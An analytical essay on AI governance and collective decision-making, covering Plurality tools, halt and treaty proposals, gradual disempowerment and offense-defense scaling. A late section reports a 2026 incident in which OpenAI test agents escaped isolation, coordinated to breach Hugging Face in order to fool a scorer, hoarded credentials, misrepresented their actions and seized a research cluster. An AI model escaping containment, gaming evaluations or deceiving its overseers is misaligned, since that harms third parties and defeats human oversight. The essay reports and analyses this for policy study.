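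Decentralising has the same difficulty, because spreading a technology also spreads whatever harm it can do. Buterin proposes choosing tools that are naturally better at protecting than at destroying, and points out that central authorities make dangerous mistakes too. This is convincing for open vaccines and air filters, but much less so for general-purpose AI models, because one model can help design both a vaccine and a virus. The principle can't settle how much today's models add to that danger, which is an empirical question.

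Defences that nobody owns also need funding. An open-source vaccine is hard to sell at a profit, and Buterin notes that most leading projects in these fields are proprietary. He funds some open work through Balvi, an organisation made possible by a cryptocurrency windfall. He is also developing "deep funding", in which jurors compare the contributions of two projects at a time and AI models extend those judgements to thousands of others. The combined results determine which projects receive money. In 2024, the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First offered founders of defensive companies a stipend and a possible investment of 250,000 dollars.

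These efforts partly answer the complaint in the ZN.UA commentary that d/acc belongs to a community with no budget and no legal responsibility. Donors and investors can pay for air filters and better software. But a liability rule needs a legislature, and the soft pause needs rival governments to make and keep an agreement.

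## Plurality: technology for cooperation across differences

A liability law or a treaty between rival governments requires people who distrust one another to decide something together. In *Plurality*, Weyl and Tang (2024) propose technology to make this easier. They call the book's subject "collaboration across diversity", meaning that people work together while remaining different. They wrote it in public with dozens of contributors and gave up the copyright.

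*Plurality*'s chapter *A Widening Gulf* cites Acemoglu and Robinson and argues that information technology is narrowing their corridor from both sides. On one side, social media, cryptography and new financial products weaken the ties between people and make laws harder to enforce. On the other, machine learning and connected sensors let a small group watch everyone else and set the rules they live by. The chapter puts engineered weapons on the first side, because a divided society is bad at acting together against them. It uses the corridor more loosely than Acemoglu and Robinson, for whom it concerns the relative strength of a state and its society.

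### The two visions Weyl and Tang reject

*Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* (Buterin, 2024) reviews the book and describes the political visions that Weyl opposes. In technocracy, AI and a small elite produce great wealth and give everyone a share, perhaps as a basic income, but other people's political opinions hardly count. In libertarianism, property and contracts settle most questions, and people protect themselves from systems they dislike by leaving. Weyl thinks technocracy risks authoritarian rule and libertarianism risks conflict. He also thinks democracies that keep their old methods will stagnate and lose to both.

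Weyl and Tang argue that both visions misunderstand what a person is. They borrow from the sociologist Georg Simmel, who thought that people become individuals by belonging to many groups. A nurse may work with one set of people, worship with another and support a football club with a third, and hardly anyone else has the same combination. Weyl and Tang therefore want institutions to take account of the connections between people, which markets and ordinary elections leave out.

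*Plurality*'s chapter *Collaborative Technology and Democracy* describes a trade-off between the depth of cooperation and its breadth. Close friends can share almost anything, but there are few of them. A market connects strangers all over the world, who learn little about each other beyond a price. The aim of collaborative technology is to allow richer exchange among people who are further apart.

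Buterin's d/acc reduces how much people need to agree. For example, an air filter protects its owner whatever the neighbours think. Plurality tries to make agreement easier to reach. Buterin illustrates the difference with a phone feature that Google announced in 2024, which analyses calls and warns the user about likely scams. The analysis happens on the phone, so no company or government receives the conversation, and Buterin considers it exactly the kind of technology he wants. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, saw it as a step towards something more oppressive. Weyl prefers Message Checker, a Taiwanese app with separate filters for web links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumours. If its maker added a filter for political opinions, users could leave that one off and keep the rest.

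### Polis: finding statements that opposing groups support

Polis is open-source software for large consultations. Participants write short statements about an issue and vote on each other's, but they can't reply, which gives them little opportunity to argue.

Polis stores the votes in a matrix with one row for each participant and one column for each statement. Agreement counts as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Many cells stay empty because few people vote on everything. With 150 statements, each participant is a point in a space of 150 dimensions, which is too many to plot. Polis therefore uses principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which the votes differ most, and places everyone on a flat map along the first two. It then groups people who are close together. The groups come from the votes alone, so nobody has to state a party or an occupation.

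Polis displays the statements that distinguish each group and those that every group supports. To find the statements with support in every group, it multiplies the groups' rates of agreement, with a small correction for groups with few votes. A large group therefore can't put a statement at the top just by outnumbering everyone else. Suppose that 80 participants form one group and 20 another. The first statement has the support of 95 per cent of the large group and 20 per cent of the small one, and the second has the support of 75 per cent of the large group and 70 per cent of the small one. In a simple count, the first statement leads by 80 per cent to 74. Before that correction, the products are 0.19 and about 0.53, so Polis ranks the second statement far higher.

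The same rule favours platitudes. Almost everyone would agree that roads should be safe, but a ministry learns nothing from hearing it. The result also depends on who took part and which statements they thought to write. A two-dimensional map can also hide a small group that disagrees along a third dimension.

*Plurality*'s chapter *Augmented Deliberation* also argues for preserving disagreement. Bridging differences can erode them, so Weyl and Tang want these tools to help new groups find each other and start new arguments. They hope the new divisions will cut across the old ones.

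### Community Notes: separating quality from viewpoint

Community Notes on X applies a similar idea to a much larger audience. In a transcript on SayIt, an archive of public conversations, Tang calls it probably the Plurality technology that reaches the most people. Users write notes that correct or add context to a post, and other users rate them. The software predicts each rating with the formula

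predicted rating = *μ* + *i*(rater) + *i*(note) + *f*(rater) × *f*(note)

Here *μ* is the average rating, and *i*(rater) measures how generous a rater is. The two *f* terms place the rater and the note on a single scale of opinion, which the software infers from the ratings. This scale usually resembles the political left-right spectrum. The product of the two terms is high when the rater and the note lean the same way. Any remaining support goes into *i*(note), and X publishes the note if this term reaches roughly 0.4.

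Suppose that the average rating is 0.2, every rater is equally generous, and left-wing raters stand at −1 and right-wing raters at +1. Ninety left-wing raters find one note helpful and ten right-wing raters do not. Its average rating is 0.9, but the formula explains the ratings with a viewpoint of −0.5 and a note term of only 0.3. A second note satisfies 80 per cent of the raters on each side. Its viewpoint is 0 and its note term is 0.6, so X would publish the second note and not the first. (The real software also penalises large values, which would lower both scores.)

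*Plurality* describes the note term as a kind of "objective quality", and the quotation marks are in the original. The term measures approval from both sides, which is good evidence of accuracy when the two sides have different prejudices but poor evidence when they share a prejudice. The single scale also misses divisions that don't follow it, such as those between religious groups within the left.

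The notes slow the spread of false posts, but they often arrive late. Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, compared posts that received a note with similar posts that did not. After a note appeared, reposts fell by about 46 per cent. Over the whole life of a post, the reduction was only about 12 per cent, because most reposts came before the note. The need for support from both sides probably adds to the delay, and it makes notes hardest to publish where opinion is most divided.

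### Quadratic funding

Software, research and clean air benefit many people who don't pay for them, so private donations leave them short of money. In *Liberal Radicalism*, Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl proposed a way for a government or foundation to match small donations. If donors give amounts *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the project receives

*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

Under quadratic funding, a project that receives 1 dollar from each of 100 people ends up with 100² = 10,000 dollars, of which the sponsor pays 9,900. If one person gives the project 100 dollars, the sponsor adds nothing. The number of donors matters more than their wealth, and the sponsor doesn't have to judge which projects deserve support.

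The square comes from the economics of shared benefits. Without matching, a donor gives until one more dollar is worth only a dollar to her, ignoring what it is worth to everyone else. Under the formula, an extra dollar from donor *i*, who has given *c*ᵢ, adds *S*/√*c*ᵢ dollars to the project's budget, where *S* is the sum of the square roots of all contributions. She therefore gives until one more dollar in the budget is worth √*c*ᵢ/*S* to her. These values add up to 1 across all donors, so the last dollar spent on the project is worth one dollar to the donors together, which is the economists' condition for the right amount of a public good.

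The proof ignores the cost of raising the sponsor's money and assumes that donors act separately. *Plurality*'s chapter *Social Markets* reports that platforms using this family of formulas, such as Gitcoin Grants, have directed more than 100 million dollars, mainly to open-source software. Sums this large give some donors good reason to coordinate.

If two friends each give 1,000 dollars to a project they own, the project receives 4,000 dollars and they make a profit of 2,000. If they give a million each, they make 2 million. One person with 100 fake accounts could turn 100 dollars into 10,000. A fixed budget limits the sponsor's loss, but the cheats then take money that would otherwise go to honest projects.

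One remedy, from Buterin, is to limit how much matching money each pair of donors can attract across all projects. Multiplying out the square in the same formula shows that the sponsor's share is a sum over pairs of donors, with each pair contributing 2√(*c*ᵢ*c*ⱼ). For 100 gifts of 1 dollar, 4,950 pairs at 2 dollars each make the 9,900. Under the limit, two strangers who agree about one project still bring in nearly the full match, while two accounts that always support the same projects soon use up their limit. This is only a partial defence because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of accounts. If each pair could attract at most 50 cents, 100 fake accounts would still take 2,475 dollars and 200 would take 9,950. Buterin calls the ideal design an open research problem.

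Honest people also coordinate, which is a deeper problem for the theory. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, studied a crowdfunding platform that had used the original formula and traced its problems to the assumption that people are isolated and selfish. They designed a replacement that accounts for connections between donors. Weyl deserves credit for helping to diagnose a fault in his own invention. But the replacement depends on information about who is connected to whom, and people who would profit from looking unconnected can hide their connections.

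Weyl and Tang would also apply the idea to voting. If 10,000 people vote independently, many of their votes cancel out, and their combined influence is typically that of only about 100 people who always vote together. They therefore propose giving *N* people with similar views closer to √*N* votes. Buterin gives an example in which Alice, Bob and Charlie agree on almost everything, while David and Eve agree on only one issue. On that issue, the first three vote yes and the other two vote no. If each pair of people has one vote to divide among the issues on which the two agree, the no side wins by 1 to 11/12.

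Giving less weight to people who vote alike might be a good way to discount a crowd of fake accounts. It would be much harder to defend to a trade union or a religious minority, whose members vote alike because the law affects them alike. They would lose influence because they are united, which at least does not happen in ordinary elections.

### The Taiwanese cases

Most of the practical evidence comes from Taiwan. In 2014 protesters occupied the legislature over a trade agreement with China. They had help from g0v (pronounced "gov-zero"), a movement of volunteer programmers who built better versions of government websites. Tang recalls in *A Strong Democracy Is a Digital Democracy* that the minister Jaclyn Tsai then went to one of the movement's events and asked for a neutral place to discuss policy. Volunteers started the platform vTaiwan with the government in 2015.

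Uber became its best-known case. Taxi drivers wanted the government to stop the company's unlicensed drivers, while many passengers liked the service. In an interview on SayIt (2016), Tang describes the process. Organisers first collected facts from the parties. The public then responded on Polis, and representatives discussed the results in meetings that anyone could watch and comment on. Finally, cabinet members decided.

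Participants on Polis first split into camps for and against Uber. As they wrote statements to win over the other side, they found common ground, and about 95 per cent supported a statement that the government should use the occasion to make taxis as good as Uber. According to the same interview (archive.tw, 2016), the first point the government ratified was that private cars dispatched through a digital platform should be legal and that cars booked by app need not be yellow. Taiwan introduced a new kind of app-based taxi in 2016. But the conflict with Uber continued, and the company left in February 2017 after the government raised its fines. It returned two months later in partnership with licensed car-rental firms.

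Hsiao, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2018) present the Uber case in *vTaiwan* as an example of an open community influencing those in power through rough consensus. Tang had an obvious interest in the result, and there was no similar dispute handled without Polis to compare it with. Polis may have revealed an agreement that ordinary negotiations would also have reached. MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* describes a similar result in a deadlocked dispute about alcohol sales, where each side turned out to be willing to give the other most of what it wanted.

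*Plurality*'s chapter *The Life of a Digital Democracy* reports that 28 issues were discussed on the platform vTaiwan and that 80 per cent of them, or about 22, led to legislative action. These were mostly about regulating technology, and the phrase "legislative action" doesn't show how closely the laws followed the discussions. At its peak vTaiwan had about 200,000 users, or 1 per cent of the population. It declined during the Covid-19 pandemic, when volunteers could no longer meet, and the government was never required to respond to it. A later official platform, Join, requires officials to answer any proposal with enough support, and about half the population has used it.

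In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry asked citizens how to curb online fraud, which often relied on advertisements with deepfakes of famous people. It texted 200,000 randomly chosen numbers and picked about 450 volunteers who together resembled the population. The volunteers discussed the problem by video in groups of about ten. Large majorities wanted platforms to verify the identity of advertisers and to share liability for victims' losses if they failed to act. The legislature passed a law with similar rules that July.

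Random invitation avoids the main weakness of vTaiwan, where a campaign could send its supporters to vote, and it makes fake accounts almost useless. It can't remove all bias, because people who answer a government text message and give up part of a weekend may be more trusting than those who delete it. Tang has since said that fraudulent advertisements fell by more than 90 per cent. If so, the credit belongs mainly to the law and its penalties, which a legislature could have passed without any panel. The panel probably helped the law pass faster and gave it legitimacy, since a platform would find it awkward to call a rule censorship when a cross-section of its users had asked for it.

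### AI as a mediator

Several hundred people can talk in small groups, but nobody can listen to all of them. Weyl and Tang call this missing ability "broad listening" and expect language models to provide it.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., *Science*, 2024) reports the best-known experiment, which involved more than 5,000 people in Britain. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several group statements, and another model predicted how each member would rank them. The members criticised the top-ranked statement, and the system revised it, giving weight to minority views. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about 8 percentage points. The researchers repeated the experiment with a representative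 sample of the British population.

The preference is modest, since 50 per cent would mean no preference. The groups also did not have to make any decisions. A taxi driver may accept a carefully worded paragraph about fair competition and still fight the regulation that follows from it. The strongest result may be that software can serve a thousand groups at once, while good human mediators are scarce.

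Candidates have tried similar tools in elections. In the 2024 race for governor of Tokyo, the engineer Takahiro Anno published his manifesto on a site for software projects and invited changes. According to *Plurality*, people submitted 104 changes in 15 days and he adopted 85. An AI version of him answered about 7,400 questions. He came fifth with 2.3 per cent of the vote, and in July 2025 he won a seat in the upper house of parliament. His success shows that some voters like the method, but not that it improved his policies.

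More recent work examines what happens before and after people use the software. Cortico (2025), a non-profit that records community conversations, proposes linking these recordings to Polis so that people can hear the voices behind the votes. Fishkin (2025), in *Trust in the Demos Isn't Naive*, argues from real cases that deliberation can reduce polarisation when people meet as equals and consider evidence. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern AI-enabled deliberation.

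A model that summarises 10,000 opinions has a good deal of power over what officials believe the public thinks, and its summary is much harder for the public to verify than a vote count. *Plurality* concedes this and recommends keeping elections and other transparent procedures as a check.

### Advice that governments can ignore

Most of these consultations are advisory, so officials can accept the convenient results and ignore the rest. Companies can do the same. *Plurality* attributes the guiding principles of Anthropic's Claude 3 to a Polis consultation. About 1,000 Americans took part in one in 2023, but Anthropic says it added only one principle from that work, on respect for disability rights, to its existing list.

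If vTaiwan's results had been binding, 1 per cent of the population would have made law for the other 99, and people with time to vote on 100 statements are rarely typical. Panels chosen by lot have a better claim to decide for everyone, but nobody can vote them out. Join's rule that officials must reply in public is a sensible compromise. It works only if voters or journalists notice a bad reply, so it depends on the kind of organised society that Acemoglu and Robinson think liberty needs.

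### Buterin's criticisms

Buterin is sympathetic to the book and contributed to it, but he thinks "Plurality" covers several ideas that don't depend on each other. Someone could accept the case for giving less weight to correlated votes and still believe that the best novels have a single author. He also finds that the principles can support opposite conclusions. They might favor billionaires as a source of variety in a world run by similar governments, or governments as a source of variety in a world run by similar billionaires. He therefore recommends Plurality as a set of ideas to add to other political philosophies, and suggests trying it first in social media, local government and blockchain communities.

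He also notices that the book has no notion of better and worse ideas, only of more and less diverse ones. Prediction markets do favor better ideas, because people who are wrong lose money, but they count a million dollars from one person the same as a dollar each from a million people. He suggests combining the two approaches by giving everyone a small subsidy to bet with.

Weyl and Tang anticipated part of this. In *Plurality* they refuse to define a single measure of social welfare, because people who cooperate across large differences usually discover that their first idea of the good was too narrow. This is a fair reason for modesty, but without such a measure their own programme is hard to evaluate. The chapter on Taiwan lists the country's strong growth, low unemployment and successful response to Covid-19, but they say that tracing the effect of so many projects is beyond its scope.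 Taiwan's semiconductor industry, rather than tools such as Polis, could explain much of the growth.

Buterin fears that one company or country could pull far ahead in AI, which would eliminate the variety that Plurality needs. He thinks Plurality's tools could prevent this through public funding and through property rules that give the inventor of something very powerful only partial ownership of it. But somebody has to enforce those rules against the leader, who has the most to lose from obeying them.

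### People who don't want to cooperate

All of these tools depend on people wanting something from each other. Taxi drivers, passengers and Uber each needed a rule that the others would accept. Someone who wants to release a pathogen needs no such rule and has no reason to write statements on Polis. Bostrom's apocalyptic residual would remain as large and dangerous as before, unless reducing isolation and resentment kept people from joining it, and there is little evidence that it does.

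Speed is another limit. *Plurality* acknowledges that talk takes time and that many decisions can't wait for it, especially when the people involved are far apart. An attack with a fast-spreading virus would leave days or hours to decide.

Taiwan's response to Covid-19 is a better guide to what Plurality could contribute. In early 2020, volunteer programmers used open government data to map which shops still had masks. According to *Plurality*, g0v members who cared about privacy worked with health officials on a contact-tracing system that stored little identifying information, and enough people used it to make it effective. Other factors helped, including Taiwan's ability as an island to close its borders and a vice-president who was an epidemiologist. Still, people are more likely to accept an intrusive measure when its critics helped design it.

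A government could use a panel like the one on fraud to decide, before any attack, which DNA orders suppliers must screen and who may see the records. That would make the controls more legitimate and harder to abuse. Suppliers and the police would still have to stop anyone who places a dangerous order.

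## Misaligned AI as a third danger

Tyranny and misuse both require AI that does what somebody wants. A police ministry can track dissidents with an AI system only if the system follows the ministry's instructions, and a terrorist can design a pathogen with one only if it follows his. In his TED talk, Harris doubted that anyone can reliably control AI. If he is right, a society could choose carefully who should hold the technology and still be harmed by it, because the holders would not control it.

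Restricting AI to a single group therefore doesn't guarantee that the AI stays under control. A government project could keep AI away from terrorists, but its engineers could lose control of a system as anyone else might, especially if they were racing a rival. Wide access stops one group from dominating the rest, but it increases the number of developers who could make that mistake.

Suppose each developer of very capable AI has a 1 per cent chance of disastrously losing control of it. If ten developers succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. One hurried project with a 10 per cent chance of failure is just as dangerous. Centralising AI reduces the danger only if it makes development more careful overall. In practice, developers copy each other's methods, so their failures would tend to coincide, and the risk from ten developers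 would be somewhat below 10 per cent.

### Central control, wide access or a halt

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare the risks of several ways to govern advanced AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. In their US National Project scenario, the American government races to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at every strategically important task, and uses it to control AI development worldwide. Their Light-Touch scenario continues the present arrangement, in which companies compete with little interference and some of them release highly capable models openly. They prefer a third scenario, Off Switch and Halt, in which countries jointly build the means to stop dangerous AI development, then stop it for as long as safety research needs,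 perhaps for decades.

The table gives their ratings. "Tyranny" stands for what they call bad lock-in, in which harmful values or a global authoritarian regime become permanent.

| Approach | Tyranny | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central control (US National Project) | High | Low | High |
| Wide access (Light-Touch) | Medium | High | High |
| Halt (Off Switch and Halt) | Medium | Low | Low |

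Barnett and Scher also consider a Threat of Sabotage, in which the United States and China slow each other down by threatening to disrupt any AI project that gets too far ahead. They rate its risk of war high, its risk of misuse low and the other two risks medium. The AI projects would need to be secure against terrorists but still vulnerable to rival governments.

The ratings are judgements, and most of the halt's advantage comes from the last column. Barnett and Scher assume that alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend, is hard and may take decades. They also expect AI to go from roughly human level to superhuman in less than ten years. On these assumptions, nobody wins a race to superintelligence, because a misaligned one would cause extinction whichever country built it. If alignment turns out to be much easier, both "high" ratings for loss of control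 would fall. Barnett and Scher admit that a halt would be difficult to implement, but they rate only a halt that works and leave out the case where most countries stop but one continues in secret.

They don't expect Buterin's defences to be enough, because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. They also think open release makes a later halt harder, because governments would know whom to contact if five companies could do the most advanced AI research, but someone would first have to find the groups if there were 5,000.

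*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at MIRI, ranks loss of control above misuse and oppression. It argues that humanity could probably survive those two, while AI that stops being a passive tool is a greater danger and harder to reverse. Its view of oppression is reasonable for most past tyrannies, which ended in defeat, revolt or the tyrant's death, but less so for a tyranny with AI police, which Bostrom feared could suppress any revolt.

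### Plans that forbid some kinds of AI

In *A Narrow Path* (2024), the campaign group ControlAI assumes that superintelligence could cause human extinction and asks what would prevent this for at least 20 years. The plan has little to do with a balance between state and society. In the first phase, countries would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems or can break out of their environment, and would limit how generally capable any system may become. In the second, international institutions would keep rivalry between states from undoing the bans. Scientists would then work out how to build very powerful AI that people can control.

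ControlAI wants countries to agree on these measures, because it thinks a solution imposed by one country would itself be dangerous. National regulators would enforce the bans, with the power to stop training runs and even dissolve companies. They would need to be independent of politicians, but in China regulators answer to the Communist Party. Foreign inspectors could check data centres there, as they check civilian nuclear plants, but the Chinese government would have to let them in, even when it had the most to gain from cheating.

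The physicist Anthony Aguirre would forbid less. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he wants to keep AI as a tool and close the "gates" to systems that could replace people. He would forbid systems that combine autonomy, generality and high capability, and allow those with two of these properties under careful management. He would also allow an automatic auction bidder, which is autonomous but can do little except bid, and a small language model, which is general but not very capable. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, would be allowed because it can only play Go.

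In the chapter *Engineering the future* he argues that people would lose surprisingly little. Biologists with excellent tools could still develop new medicines, though more slowly, and humanity could build the forbidden systems later if it learned how to do so safely. But people who die in the meantime gain nothing from later cures. About 60 million people die each year. If the forbidden systems could prevent a tenth of these deaths, a ten-year delay would mean 60 million more deaths, or 0.75 per cent of a world population of 8 billion. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who thinks AI could well kill everyone will readily accept the delay, but someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand won't, because the delay could then cut the risk by at most 0.1 percentage points.

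The line between a tool and an autonomous system is hard to enforce. A developer can turn a model that answers questions into an agent, which carries out tasks by itself, by adding a program that lets the model use a computer and feeds the results back to it. A regulator who approved the model might never see the program.

Aguirre would require guarantees for any autonomy, each consisting of a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. That probability would have to be very small. If an assistant has a one-in-a-million chance of doing serious damage on each task and handles 100 million tasks a day, it does serious damage about 100 times a day. He hopes mathematical proof could supply such guarantees, for instance that a person can always shut a system down, but today programmers can prove such things only for quite short programs.

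He also takes tyranny seriously. He expects powerful AI to concentrate power in companies, governments or the AI systems themselves, and he recognises an "acute tension" between spreading AI and keeping it safe. He would restrict the release of powerful open-weight models because users can remove their safeguards. He suggests spreading the benefits instead through public AI developers, a national fund that owns shares in AI companies and pays dividends to citizens, and assistants with a legal duty to put their users first. Such an assistant would help a tenant argue with a landlord's AI, but it would help her less if her landlord were the government that licenses the assistants.

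### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI system ever rebelled. Governments and companies serve people partly under pressure from voters and customers, and partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI does the work and brings in the revenue, governments and companies no longer need people. Governments that live on oil money already show some of this effect, since they can ignore citizens who pay them little tax.

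Each step could be sensible for whoever takes it. A bank replaces its loan officers because its competitors have, and a ministry follows AI advice because the advice is better. The losses also reinforce one another, because companies that no longer depend on workers can spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suit them. Making every AI system obey its owner would not stop this, since owners would still have good reasons to replace people.

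Kulveit and colleagues propose a plausible mechanism but have no historical case in which people lost economic value across the board. They may also underrate what citizens could do with AI that obeys them. If AI assistants honestly warned voters about the trend, voters could tax AI companies or require human decisions in courts and ministries while their votes still counted. A halt would only postpone the problem. Wide access would intensify the competition that drives it. Of the three, a central project could leave a government with the least need for its citizens, because machines could replace its officials and soldiers.

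### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested, with reduced safeguards, how well several of its models could attack computer systems. Agents running these models were supposed to work in isolation, but they got onto the internet and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model.

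OpenAI let three outside investigators work on its premises for a total of six days. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, presents their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's two investigators, recalls in a personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), that about 1,200 agents that should have been separate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 of them worked together on the attack.

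The agents found a way to get the test answers within four hours, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). But they concluded that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, so most of those involved attacked Hugging Face to learn how to deceive the scorer, not to steal answers. OpenAI found that its scorer didn't check for cheating, and the attack gained the agents nothing.

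OpenAI had complete authority over the models but didn't control them. One of its teams noticed forbidden internet access and communication between agents in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant this was, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until 20 July. If the world had only one AI developer, no separate company could have raised the alarm.

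The breach also strengthens the case against wide access. OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Many organisations could then run similar agents with fewer security staff than OpenAI has.

### What the agents were trying to do

Nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack another company, so the incident is misalignment in the ordinary sense. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considered it a failure of alignment as much as of security. It is much less clear that the agents had lasting goals of their own. The evidence mainly suggests that they were breaking rules to pass a test, rather than seeking to survive or gain power whatever their task. OpenAI said the models were trying to solve the evaluation, and Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira told Fortune that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things".

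The test's difficulty seems to have mattered a great deal. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Training agents to give up might therefore be a partial remedy. OpenAI also found that this kind of cheating became more common during training and earned rewards, so training probably made it worse.

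Focus on the task doesn't explain all of the agents' behaviour. Some risked failing their own tests to help the others, and some collected access and passwords because these might be useful to the group. Researchers have long worried that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources, and here a trivial goal was enough to make agents seek them. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined, agents misrepresented what they were doing. They were trying to fool the automatic scorer, but a person reading the transcript could have been fooled as well.

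Cotra felt that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She fears that a future group of agents could hide inside an AI company, recruit newer models and gradually take over its work. There is no scale for measuring "halfway", and a reader of her essay suggested that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their task. METR also describes one agent that declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

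The investigators examined only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had chosen. According to OpenAI, the agents then turned back to its internal networks, and by 19 July they had full administrative control of a research cluster. The outside investigators didn't study this access, although Cotra's scenario concerns this kind of access inside an AI company. METR has since called for fuller independent investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions they would need to answer, such as whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances.

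### If alignment is easier or progress is slower

An optimist can point out that OpenAI noticed the agents, stopped them and identified likely causes before any catastrophe occurred. If AI systems fail in small ways before they fail in large ones, developers can correct them, as engineers do with aircraft. OpenAI is now using more computing power to monitor its models' reasoning and applying stricter alignment requirements throughout development.

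This works only while failures stay visible, and a misaligned AI, unlike an aircraft with a design fault, could learn to pass inspections. OpenAI improved its monitoring when it already knew what to look for, and Cotra thinks these agents could easily have been stealthier if they had wanted to fool people.

A sudden jump to superintelligence may also be less likely than MIRI fears. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI system able to improve itself would have the same reason as people to fear a more capable successor, which might not share its goals. But the argument assumes that the system has goals it wants to protect, which is itself a form of the danger. It also doesn't cover human developers, who can use AI to build the successor. In Salib's view, if self-improvement is less likely, regulators should pay more attention to other AI risks.

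### Could a halt lead to tyranny?

The measures that could stop misaligned AI might require the kind of power that makes people fear tyranny. Barnett and Scher reply that every safe route to superintelligence involves some coordinated control, and that a treaty with equal obligations for all is the least authoritarian version. Such a treaty is certainly better than one country using superintelligence to force a halt on everyone else, but it binds governments to each other and does little to protect their citizens. Two dictatorships could fully comply while using the treaty's registers of chips and researchers against their opponents.

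The power a halt requires depends on what governments have to watch. Today they could concentrate on large data centres, which are few and easy to find. Aguirre claims that limits on computing power need no "privacy-shattering surveillance". That may be true of the limits themselves, but one of his enforcement options would let an authority license each user's computing in small amounts and switch off a model by withholding the next licence. The authority could then cut off a newspaper's models and leave those of the police running. Buterin's soft pause uses the same signatures for every machine, so it could not single out users in this way.

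The most detailed recent plan is meant to avoid this by having rivals monitor each other. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and five co-authors. They want to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade or more. Under their Plan A, the United States and China would forbid AI from rapidly improving itself, so that superintelligence arrives around 2040. 80,000 Hours reports that the large data centres used for training would have to publish their research, while those serving customers would stay private. Rodriguez and Cox add that the plan is meant to distribute AI's power widely and keep the process reversible.

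American and Chinese auditors would work in each other's data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, each side could then be confident of seeing at least 98.5 per cent of the other's chips. The remainder could still matter, because a country with 4 million advanced chips might have 60,000 out of sight.

Better methods also reduce the number of chips that a dangerous system needs. If the requirement halved every year, a threshold of 100,000 chips would fall to about 100 in a decade. Inspectors who began with a few dozen large data centres would eventually have to inspect universities and small businesses, where people use the same chips for medical research and video editing. Uranium is easier to control because inspectors can monitor enrichment plants without monitoring the people who use the electricity.

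Governments could try to stop the requirement from falling by banning the research that reduces it. Article IX of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* would have each country set up an agency to track researchers in neighbouring fields and penalise anyone who does forbidden work. Szilard's colleagues in Bostrom's story faced much the same policy. If a government enforced the ban loosely, the requirement would keep falling and inspectors would have to check ever smaller computers. To enforce it strictly, the government would have to know what its scientists were thinking about.

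## How dangerous is wide access to capable AI?

A government that tracks what its scientists are working on greatly reduces liberty. Whether that loss is justified depends partly on how much harm people would do if anyone could use the most capable AI. Bostrom's argument for preventive policing assumes a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a few people can cause mass destruction. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse under wide access as high. Buterin thinks better defences could contain much of the danger if people build them in time.

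### When attackers and defenders get the same tool

If attackers and defenders both become twice as good, it might seem that nothing changes. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, show that a great deal can change. One of their models concerns the search for software flaws. A program has *N* flaws, of which attackers find *A* and defenders find *D*, and neither side's discoveries depend on the other's. Defenders repair whatever they find. On average, the number of flaws that attackers can still use is

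*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

The table applies this to a program with 100 flaws. The last column also accounts for the fact that many organisations don't install every repair, which the model leaves out.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if everyone installs the repairs | Usable flaws in a system with 80% of the repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 |
| 90 | 9 | 25 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 |

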